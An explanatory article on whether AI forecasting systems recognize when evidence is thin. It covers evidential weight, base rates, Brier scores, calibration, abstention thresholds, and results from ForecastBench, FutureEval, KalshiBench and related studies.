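# Whether machine forecasters recognize when they have too little information

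## What a forecaster should do when evidence is thin

A machine forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities or ranges for unknown outcomes, such as who will win an election, what a price will be in June, or how many people an epidemic will put in hospital. It is usually a language model, working alone or with search tools, though statistical and weather models also make such forecasts. The best systems now score about as well as skilled human forecasters on several benchmarks. The usual human comparison group is superforecasters, people whose records in forecasting tournaments place them among the most accurate participants.

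*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical design for a machine forecaster. The language model writes search queries, collects articles published before the forecast date, rates them for relevance, and summarizes the most relevant ones. It then produces several forecasts, and the median becomes the answer. The search step, called retrieval, may find nothing useful, but the system still produces a forecast.

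Suppose someone asks a machine forecaster twice whether a certain country's finance minister will leave office before the end of March. The first search returns forty recent articles, and the second returns none. Suppose also that 15% of finance ministers leave office in a period of that length. This is the base rate, or how often an outcome occurs among comparable past cases. With forty articles, the forecast can reasonably move far from 15%, for example because a coalition partner has demanded the minister's resignation or the prime minister has just reappointed him. Evidence is thin when there are few or no relevant reports, a short data history, or no comparable past cases. With no articles, the forecast should stay close to 15%, and the forecaster should be ready to change it as soon as a report turns up.

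An empty search can be informative. If the national papers cover the ministry every day and none of them reports a resignation, a resignation is less likely, and 10% may be a better forecast than 15%. An empty search gives no reason to lower the forecast if the search tool failed or the collection holds no newspapers from that country.

A forecaster with little evidence has four sensible options: it can move its probability toward the base rate, widen its range if the question asks for a quantity, decline to answer (which researchers call abstention), or look for more evidence. The best choice depends on the form of the question, the consequences of a wrong answer, and whether more evidence can be found.

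### Weight and direction

If a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the best forecast for heads on the next toss is 50%. The best forecast is also 50% for a coin that has never been tossed and could have any bias, but no past tosses support that forecast.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) distinguished probability, which reflects the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, from "weight", which reflects the total amount of relevant evidence. He used the example of two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing white is one half for either urn, but Keynes held that the argument for one half has more weight when the proportion is known. In his account, a new relevant fact can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes returned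 to the idea in his later economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he warned in the *General Theory* against relying on matters that are "very uncertain" and added that he did not mean "very improbable".

Keynes's sense of "weight of evidence" is the one that matters when evidence is thin, but the phrase has other uses. Peden (2018) points out that it sometimes means the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that lawyers use it for the balance of evidence on guilt or innocence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it means the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This logarithm is positive when the evidence favors the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it, whereas weight in Keynes's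 sense does not depend on which side the evidence favors.

Uncertainty is epistemic if more information would remove it, and aleatoric if no information available in advance would. When the forecast for a coin's next toss is 50%, the total variance is 0.25. If the forecaster initially treats every possible bias as equally likely, doubt about the bias accounts for a third of that variance (1/12 out of 1/4) for the untossed coin, but only about 0.1% for the coin already tossed a thousand times. The rest is chance. The same distinction applies to real questions, though they rarely divide so neatly. A forecaster who has read nothing about a close election faces mostly epistemic uncertainty, and one who has read every poll may still be near 50%.

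The weight of the evidence doesn't matter for a single forecast of a single toss, because both coins should get the same probability. Keynes himself was unsure that the theory of weight had much practical significance. But weight does matter for other questions. A forecaster asked for a 90% range for the long-run share of heads should give roughly 47% to 53% for the tossed coin and 5% to 95% for the untossed one. If the next toss of each coin comes up heads, the forecast for the tossed coin should barely move, while the forecast for the untossed coin should rise from 50% to 67%.

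*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures that second difference. It defines the weight of a belief as the number of new observations the belief is worth. An ideal observer who starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 50%, but one more head raises the first to 60% and the second to only about 51%. To measure this weight in a language model, the researchers gave the model some old evidence, added sixteen new tosses, and compared how strongly its answer followed the old evidence with how strongly it followed the new.

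The experiment tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. An ideal observer would treat 64 old tosses as worth 64 new ones. In the models, the old tosses counted as 20 to 53 new ones when the text listed them one by one, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the figure was between 58 and 67 in both formats. Coin tosses are very different from news reports, and the experiment covers only beliefs that a model forms from the text it is given. Still, it shows that a model can give the right probability while overestimating or underestimating how much evidence supports it, and that nobody could detect this error from the probability alone.

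Some philosophers would make the forecast itself show how much evidence supports it, by representing a belief as a set of probabilities. A coin known to be fair gets the single value 0.5, and a coin of unknown bias gets everything from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out their case, drawing on James M. Joyce's 2005 distinction between the weight and the balance of evidence. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference between the coins already shows up in how far each belief would move under new evidence, a property they call resilience. Resilience accounts for revision, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the coin known to be fair. The width of a set is also an imperfect measure of the weight of evidence, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other leave the set wide even though there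 is plenty of evidence. Readers can't judge resilience from a machine forecaster's bare "50%", so anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it has to ask for a range, a confidence statement or a revision in light of new evidence.

### Falling back on the base rate

The standard score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a share m of some set of questions come true and a forecaster says q to all of them. The expected score is

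m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = m(1 − m) + (q − m)².

The last term is zero only when q equals m. With a base rate of 15%, always saying 15% scores 0.1275, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, about twice as bad. People often use 50% to mean "don't know", but on these questions it puts the probability of the event at more than three times the base rate.

Lu and Zhang's data give a real case with almost exactly these numbers. They took 500 resolved questions that ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, had drawn from prediction platforms. Fifteen percent of the events came true, so forecasting 15% on every question scores 0.127. All five of their setups, which used small language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did worse. The best scored 0.159 without any news. The worst, which had retrieved news, scored 0.250, the same as forecasting 50% on every question. Market prices at the same moment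 scored 0.074, so the questions were quite forecastable. These models are far behind the best current systems, so their results are weak evidence about those systems. The flat 15% forecast also has an unfair advantage, because nobody knew the exact share until the questions had resolved. A forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier questions.

A forecaster should decide how far to move from the base rate by converting it to odds and multiplying by the Bayes factor of the evidence. For the finance minister, the base rate of 15% is odds of about 0.18 to 1. A stray rumor that is twice as likely to appear if the minister is leaving raises the forecast to 26%, and evidence twenty times as likely raises it to 78%. With no evidence, the factor is 1 and the forecast stays at 15%.

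The same principle holds across a whole set of forecasts. Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster and look at all the questions to which it gave some probability p. A share p of them come true, so the expected squared error on them is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), or p − p². Now average over all the forecasts. The average of p is the base rate m, because calibrated forecasts are right on average. The average of p² is m² plus the variance of the forecasts. Therefore

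expected Brier score = m(1 − m) − variance of the forecasts.

As evidence thins, a good forecaster's probabilities should cluster more closely around the base rate. A calibrated forecaster can beat the base rate only if its forecasts vary, and it needs information to vary them without losing calibration. Suppose 15% of questions come true, and a forecaster can sort them into two groups: four fifths of the questions, where 5% come true, and the rest, where 55% do. If it forecasts 5% for the first group and 55% for the second, its forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and its score improves from 0.1275 to 0.0875. If it cannot sort the questions at all, it forecasts 15% for every one and the variance is zero. In Lu and Zhang's set, the market's score of 0.074 would correspond, if the prices were calibrated, to forecasts with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

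A forecaster that varies its probabilities without the information to justify it scores worse for doing so. The Brier score equals m(1 − m), where m is the base rate, minus a term for how much the real frequencies differ between groups of forecasts (resolution), plus a term for how far the stated probabilities lie from those frequencies (miscalibration). *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports a resolution of 0.0081 and a miscalibration of 0.0391 for 257 cases in which language-model agents committed to a call. Miscalibration worsened the agents' score by nearly five times as much as resolution improved it, so they would have scored better by repeating the base rate.

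A forecaster can fall back on the base rate only if there is one. Keynes observed that, if probabilities are understood as frequencies, weight rises when a forecaster can use a narrower class of comparable cases, such as finance ministers in coalition governments rather than all finance ministers. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and at some point the frequency itself becomes a guess. Some questions have no comparable cases at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is unclear what probability to give to the next object being toothpaste. Forecasters face milder versions of this problem whenever a technology or a political arrangement is new, and the other three responses are more useful in those cases.

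### How good calibration on average can hide the failure

Suppose a system gives its favored outcome an 80% chance on every question. Half the questions come with plenty of evidence, and on those the favored outcome occurs 95% of the time. The other half come with almost none, and on those it occurs 65% of the time. Across all the questions it occurs 80% of the time, so the system would pass an ordinary calibration check, even though its forecasts are 15 points too high when evidence is thin and 15 points too low when it is plentiful.

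The usual summary statistic misses this completely. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts forecasts into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps. Here there is one group and its gap is zero. Calculating calibration by amount of evidence, with separate checks for evidence-rich and evidence-poor questions, gives a gap of 0.15 in each half. (ECE has a more mundane weakness too. For the agents' calls just mentioned it came to 0.079 with five groups and 0.211 with ten, on identical data.)

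The apparent calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If three quarters of the questions were evidence-poor, outcomes the system rated 80% likely would occur only 72.5% of the time. For someone who used it only for obscure local questions, the figure would be 65%. A benchmark built from prediction-market questions, which people chose partly because they attract attention, could easily have a larger share of evidence-rich questions than a user would bring.

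Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) proved a general version of this point in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They consider one question under several "evidence states", each showing a different part of the available information, and compare the model's confidence in each state with its real chance of answering correctly. The mean squared gap between the two is the sum of two parts. The first is the error in the model's average confidence on the question. The second depends only on whether confidence changes by the same amount as the chance of success when the evidence changes. A model can bring the first part to zero and pass the calibration test perfectly by always giving the question's average chance of success as its confidence, but this does not reduce the second part. If we treat the two halves of the example above as rich and poor states of the same questions, the first part is zero and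 the second is 0.0225. The system's Brier score would improve by exactly that amount if it gave 95% and 65% instead of 80%.

The system in the example lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates forecasts that prove right from those that prove wrong, whatever the overall level of confidence. A forecaster can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested language models on real soccer matches and asked them for an overall confidence rating as well as probabilities for home win, draw and away win. The result a model rated most likely occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. The ratings therefore helped identify which forecasts to trust, although they could not be read as probabilities of being right.

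### Ranges from a short record

For quantities, a forecaster usually gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true value. A forecaster whose 90% intervals have 76% coverage is overconfident, just like one who gives events an 80% chance when they happen 65% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster has four past values of some quantity, all from the same normal distribution, and wants a 90% range for the next one. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the forecaster takes the average of the four, plus or minus 1.645 times their sample standard deviation. This is a natural mistake, and the resulting range contains the next value only about 76% of the time.

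A forecaster who has four past values and gives a 90% range of 1.645 sample standard deviations on each side of their average overlooks two sources of error. The average is itself uncertain, which raises the variance of the difference between it and the next value from σ² to σ²(1 + 1/4). The sample standard deviation is also a rough estimate that often comes out too small. Dividing the difference by the sample standard deviation times √1.25 gives a quantity that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than the normal. On that scale, the forecaster's range extends 1.645/√1.25, or about 1.47, on each side of zero, and it covers the next value about 76% of the time. Covering 90% takes 2.63 sample standard deviations on each side, a range 60% wider. With thirty past values, the forecaster's method would already cover about 88%, so the correction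 matters mainly when the record is short. The calculation also assumes that the next value comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and where that is doubtful, even 2.63 is too small.

Some forecasting methods aim to give a wider range of outcomes when evidence is thin. *LEAP* (2026) describes a method in which a language model interprets each piece of evidence separately before the method combines the results into a forecast. When the evidence is sparse or weakly relevant, the spread of probable outcomes is usually wider. The method cannot recover information that the search never found, according to the paper's limitations section.

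The width of a range, though, doesn't directly measure how much evidence there is. In Keynes's counterexample, a quantity might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most likely, and new evidence then rules out 6 and 7. The forecaster knows more than before, but the remaining possibilities can be more spread out. More evidence usually narrows ranges, but it can widen them when it reveals a new possibility or rules out middle values. A fair test of ranges therefore measures how often they contain the true value, separately for short and long records, and doesn't simply reward width.

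### Declining to answer

When abstention makes sense depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and no answer earns nothing. A forecaster with a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) from answering. That exceeds zero only if

p > k/(1 + k).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a forecaster should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 75% if the penalty is three times the reward, and to 90% if it is nine times. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and even a blind guess raises the expected score, which is one way that training rewards can favor guessing.

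A forecaster should sometimes answer even when it has little evidence. If it knows only the base rate for the finance minister, it can answer "no, the minister will stay" and be right 85% of the time. It should answer if the penalty for being wrong is threefold, but abstain until it learns more if the penalty is ninefold. If it may state a probability and is judged only by its Brier score, it can always say 15% and expect to score no worse than the base rate. Abstaining is useful when someone needs a definite answer, or when a user might mistake "15%" for a finding about this particular minister.

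Selective prediction applies the threshold to a whole set of questions. The system answers only the questions where its confidence passes the threshold, and evaluators judge it by both the error rate on its answers and the share of questions it answered. Either measure alone is easy to game. For example, a system can lower its error rate by answering only one trivial question. Raising the threshold should lower the error rate, and how quickly the rate falls measures discrimination.

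Li, Shung and Stadie report figures for two sets of questions. In MedQA, as used here, the model names a diagnosis from medical licensing cases, and in MuSiQue it answers questions that require linking facts from several paragraphs. These questions, unlike forecasts, have known answers, but the same logic applies. The researchers measured the model's confidence before any special training, using both the probability it gave to choosing "answer" over "seek more information" and the percentage it stated when asked.

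| Share answered | MedQA, by choice probability | MedQA, by stated percentage | MuSiQue, by choice probability | MuSiQue, by stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 10% | 6.3% wrong | 25.7% wrong | 44.8% wrong | 47.5% wrong |
| Most confident 30% | 22.2% wrong | 26.6% wrong | 54.7% wrong | 52.3% wrong |
| Most confident 50% | 34.6% wrong | 36.7% wrong | 60.6% wrong | 65.3% wrong |

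On the medical questions, keeping only the answers with the highest choice probability improves accuracy substantially. Ranking answers by the model's stated percentage works less well. Narrowing from the top 30% to the top 10% barely improves accuracy, because the answers the model said it was most confident in were no more reliable than those it said it was fairly confident in. On MuSiQue, even the top 10% of answers are wrong nearly half the time.

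This table depends only on how a model ranks the questions by confidence. If a model overstated every confidence by 20 points, the same questions would still make up its top 10% and the error rates would not change. The k/(1 + k) rule is more demanding because it compares confidence with a fixed number. An overconfident model will therefore answer many questions on which it will lose points on average, even if it ranks its forecasts well.

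### Looking for more

The remaining option is to gather more information. Keynes cites Bernoulli's maxim that we should take into account all the information we have, and asks whether we should also get all the information we can. He saw that at some point more searching is no longer worth the trouble, but he found "no evident principle" for deciding where that point lies.

A forecaster can decide whether to search by weighing the expected improvement in its score against the effort of searching. If it is calibrated, its expected forecast after a search equals its present one, and the expected improvement in its Brier score, where lower is better, equals the variance of its forecast after the search. Suppose its forecast about the finance minister is 15%, and a search of the local press has a one in ten chance of finding news that would raise it to 78%. Finding nothing would lower it to 8%.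 The variance is then about 0.044, so searching reduces the expected score from 0.1275 to about 0.083.

Tossing the untossed coin once improves the forecast for its next toss by about 0.028 on average. For the coin already tossed a thousand times, one more toss improves the forecast by only 0.00000025 on average, so searching further is pointless. Both forecasts are 50%, so a forecaster can't tell from the probability alone whether to keep looking. It also needs some sense of how much of its uncertainty is epistemic.

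More text is not necessarily more evidence. Some MuSiQue questions have several steps, each of which depends on the answer to the one before. Given the first two of three necessary paragraphs, a model answered correctly only 6% of the time, but before any special training it gave a 71% probability to answering at once. Each relevant-looking paragraph had raised its confidence, although it needed the last one to succeed. A forecaster with forty articles that all repeat one early rumor is in a similar position, and counting the articles would wrongly classify its question as rich in evidence.

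### The test

These responses all require a forecaster's confidence to fall as much as its accuracy when information becomes scarce, and an outside observer can check whether it does. Li, Shung and Stadie express this as an equation in which the change in confidence from one evidence state to another equals the change in the chance of success. One of their medical cases concerns a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. With only the patient's history, the model named the disease in two of ten attempts, and its confidence before answering was 0.96. With the X-ray and a decisive biopsy added, it succeeded in all ten attempts and its confidence was 1.00, so accuracy rose by 80 percentage points while confidence rose by 4.

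The test is harder to run on forecasts because an event such as an election happens only once, so researchers have to score forecasts over many questions. They can compare groups of questions that differ in how much evidence was available, or vary how much evidence a model sees on the same questions. The second method is cleaner where it is possible, because groups of questions can also differ in difficulty.

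A test should compare how far a forecaster's confidence falls with how far its accuracy falls, because low confidence isn't good in itself. Suppose the answer is "yes" to 15% of the questions, and a forecaster is right 95% of the time when it has good reports. When it has none, it can still be right 85% of the time by always saying "no". It passes if its confidence drops from 95% to 85%, and fails if its confidence stays at 95% or drops to 50%.

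## Results from forecasting tournaments and benchmarks

Two ongoing competitions, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare machine forecasters with skilled people, and in both the best machines now do about as well as the people. The competitions are designed to measure overall accuracy, so their headline results don't show how machines forecast when they have little information. Some of the more detailed results do, as do a few smaller studies of calibration.

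### How accurate the best systems are

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Dataset questions ask how a public data series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will move, and software generates them from templates. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already bet on the answer or given forecasts.

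In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not find a difference, but they do not show that there is none. Machines look stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

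Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days later. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is easy to check its main objection that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The participants worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update often. The Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. It also warns that the statistical link between 2024 and now becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with machines outperforming humans. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

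To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, the benchmark takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market price's Brier score on the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 resolved questions and the market scored 0.100, a margin of 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a later and entirely different set of questions. Comparing the two margins assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026, which nobody can test without fresh human forecasts. The margins are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi.

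Each season, Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs FutureEval, pays ten professional forecasters with strong records to answer some of the same questions as the bots, and hides their forecasts so that no bot can copy them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. On a question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. The bots would trail by 0.26 points if they gave 49.87% to an outcome that happened and the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points, equivalent to giving that outcome 41%.

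Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring. But the trend has persuaded at least one skeptic. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. (He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.)

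### How much information the questions supply

Good average scores can hide overconfidence on questions with little evidence. Neither the institute's July announcement nor the spring 2026 analysis by Metaculus sorts results by how much evidence forecasters had, so the kind of question has to serve as a rough guide to that.

Dataset questions are designed to come with a long record. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that language models are well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates. Good scores on these questions show that machines can use a base rate when they have the data to compute one. Many FutureEval questions are also well documented. Typical ones from the spring season asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March, and all of them resolved within months.

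Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that some of the benchmark's questions resolve in a week and others take ten years. The long ones can't affect the scores yet. In early 2026 the resolved questions leaned toward short horizons and topics with plenty of data, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has argued that people will keep their advantage where data are sparse, because machines are "backward looking by definition". Hatch is an interested party, and the benchmark results so far neither support nor refute his prediction.

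ForecastBench's market questions seem more promising than its other questions because many concern one-off events, but the market price supplied with them limits what they can show about whether forecasters recognize when they have too little information. The price is recorded ten days before forecasts are due, and the superforecasters of 2024 had it as well. An entrant with the price in its prompt knows roughly what everyone else thought, even if it has no articles. It would be in the same position if a search for news about the finance minister returned only the current betting odds on a resignation.

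Dominus worked out what the price is worth. ForecastBench converts scores to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. For market questions the formula is

index = 100 × (1 − √(0.077 + d)),

where 0.077 was the market's average Brier score on August 11, 2026, and d is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. Superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. A forecaster that simply repeated the price it was shown would score 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than that.

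Repeating the market price is a good response to thin evidence. It is like falling back on a base rate, but one that is better than most forecasters could work out themselves. Any entrant that had the price and still scored below 70.9 moved away from it without enough information to justify doing so.

In the same analysis, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions did significantly worse than the market, and none reliably beat it. Dominus describes the comparison as one with the price that entrants "were handed", but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on 3,175 questions), so the test is harder than the description suggests. The correction for running 527 tests is also so strict that a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001, and the resampling method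 can't produce one smaller than 0.0005. Tested on their own, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The overall result therefore describes the field fairly but somewhat understates how well these two leaders did.

Market prices may explain much of the machines' apparent skill. An earlier institute post, which Good Judgment cites, reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

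### What happens without the price

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models without the tools that tournament entrants use. Each run covers the same questions twice, once with the price in the prompt and once without, which is close to an experiment on forecasting with limited information. Dominus reports a median index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the price helped in 29 of 30 runs.

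Without the price, these models did hardly better than a forecaster who says 50% every time. They could have done much better by always forecasting the base rate, which requires no information about the individual questions. In Lu and Zhang's sample of ForecastBench market questions, that strategy scored 0.053 worse than the market, which the formula converts to an index of about 64. The two samples of questions differ, but even a rough guess that most such events don't happen would have captured most of the gain. The baseline models evidently did not stay near the base rate when they had little information.

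That failure was found in bare models and may not carry over to the systems at the top of the leaderboard, which search for news and combine several forecasts. Some of these systems' caution also comes from their developers. Metaculus prompts its own FutureEval bots to give the outcome if nothing changes and tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice was useful in the spring season, when 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Bot makers also recommended tactics against overconfidence to one another, though they disagreed about whether to adjust a model's probabilities afterward. A suitably cautious forecast from such a system may reflect what its developer knows about thin evidence more than the model's own recognition that it has too little information.

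The scoring rules also give forecasters little reason to abstain. ForecastBench fills in a missing forecast at 50% and requires answers to at least 95% of the questions for a place on the leaderboard. FutureEval ranks bots by the sum of their scores, where zero is the average performance on a question, so a bot gains by skipping a question only if it expects to score below average. On a question where all the bots are equally ignorant, answering doesn't lower a bot's total on average. Two bots in spring 2026 had averages high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus has a sensible reason for this rule, since a high average over a few questions may be luck. But the ranking doesn't distinguish a bot that had good reason to decline hard questions from one that was unreliable or lucky.

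### Calibration with no news at all

KalshiBench tests calibration on questions about which every model has little information. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, that resolved in October and November 2025. Nel gave five models, all from the second half of 2025, each question and its resolution rules but no news or market price, so they had to rely on their training, which ended between April and October 2025. Nel also instructed the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

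Nel calculated that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. Forty percent of the events came true, so always forecasting 40% would score 0.240. Claude scored 0.227, and the other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

Those four scores are probably wrong. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but put the probability of "yes" below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times but put "yes" below 50% only 42 times, and the other two low scorers show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude, which appears best calibrated, followed the answer format, and its two counts nearly agree, at 191 and 177. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration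 is doubtful for the same reason, since it rests mainly on GPT-5.2 having the largest calibration error.

Other figures in the study should hold however a model interpreted the instruction, because they compare the model's confidence in the side it favored with whether its answer was right.

| Model | Average confidence | Right overall | Right when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
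| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 85.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 67.6% |

The models were a little more accurate than always answering "no", which would have been right 60% of the time, but all of them were overconfident. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by between about 4 points for Claude and 16 for Qwen3. More worryingly, the last column shows that Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 were right barely more often than usual when they were more than 90% confident, so their confidence was almost useless for picking out which forecasts to trust. Confidence was somewhat more informative for Claude and DeepSeek, but even their most confident answers were wrong 15% to 21% of the time.

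Other things equal, a model with an earlier training cutoff should be less confident about events in October. Qwen3's cutoff was in June and DeepSeek's was in October, yet Qwen3 was 8 points more confident. The models differ in too many other ways for this to prove much. A more informative test would ask one model about events increasingly long after its cutoff and check whether its confidence and accuracy fall together.

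### The same news under two prompts

Janna Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested twelve models, the newest from mid-2025, on 464 questions from Metaculus tournaments in the second half of 2024. Before forecasting, each model read short summaries of up to 30 related news articles. Most of the models were overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1, for example, was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but its forecasts above that were much too high.

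Lu then kept the articles the same but replaced the request for a forecast with a request for a script in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event on the day its outcome is known. The prompt stressed that the two are never wrong. Under this prompt, two versions of Claude Sonnet became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model under the ordinary prompt, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

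The evidence had not changed, so an ideal forecaster would have given the same probabilities both times. Large shifts from wording alone make it harder to treat a stated probability as a measure of how much the model knows. They also complicate attempts to fix overconfidence by telling a model to be careful, because a prompt that corrects it on some questions could produce excessive doubt on others. However, the script was an odd request that few people would use for real forecasts.

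Lu concludes that experts remained far ahead of the models, but compares the experts' median Brier score across questions (0.0225) with o3's average (0.135). Most Brier scores are small and a few are very large, so the median is usually much lower than the average. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. On the smaller set of questions from late 2024, it was 0.122, against 0.139 for o3. These averages do not show a sixfold gap, although experts and models did not answer identical sets of questions.

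### Forecasts sorted by the articles found

An older study comes closest to measuring accuracy by amount of evidence. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster around two versions of GPT-4 and tested it on 914 questions that opened after June 1, 2023. They had it forecast each question as of up to five dates between the question's opening and closing, using only news published by each date. The system used summaries of up to 15 articles and combined six forecasts into one. Overall it scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecast of people on the forecasting platforms.

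The researchers then used a separate validation set to find conditions under which the system did well relative to this crowd. They identified three: the crowd was unsure, the question had opened recently, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. They applied these conditions to the test questions, with the following results.

| Forecasts counted | System | Crowd | Share of forecasts | Share of questions |
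|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% | 56% |
| First three of the five dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 66% | 100% |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 84% | 94% |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% | 43% |

(The paper also gives 84% as the share for the early dates, but three dates out of five can hardly make up that much, and the 66% in its text is more plausible.)

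When all three conditions held, the system beat the crowd by a margin that Halawi and colleagues call significant. The success is modest, because the system scored only 0.010 better than a constant forecast of 50%, and the crowd scored 0.003 better than that forecast. The conditions had selected questions that almost nobody could forecast. They also suited a system that tends to hedge. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence had become decisive, but this does little harm to its score on questions where the crowd's forecast is between 30% and 70%.

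Requiring at least five articles did not improve the system's standing against the crowd. The system's score improved from 0.179 to 0.175, but the crowd's improved more, and the gap grew from 0.030 to 0.033. The shares in the table imply that forecasts with fewer than five articles scored roughly 0.20 for the system and 0.19 for the crowd. Both did worse on these forecasts, and the crowd's score worsened more. Questions with little coverage were probably harder for everyone, whatever the system's search had found. On the validation questions, the system had overtaken the crowd as the number of articles rose, but that pattern did not hold on new questions. The system's advantage where the crowd was unsure also shrank, from 0.047 to 0.002.

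The researchers set the article threshold after studying earlier results, and software counted the articles. The model did not judge whether there were too few. Any developer could add such a rule, but it doesn't show that the model recognizes when it has too little information. The scores also don't show whether it does, because a Brier score of 0.20 on forecasts with few articles could come from a cautious system or from one that was confident and often right. Only measuring calibration at different amounts of evidence would distinguish the two.

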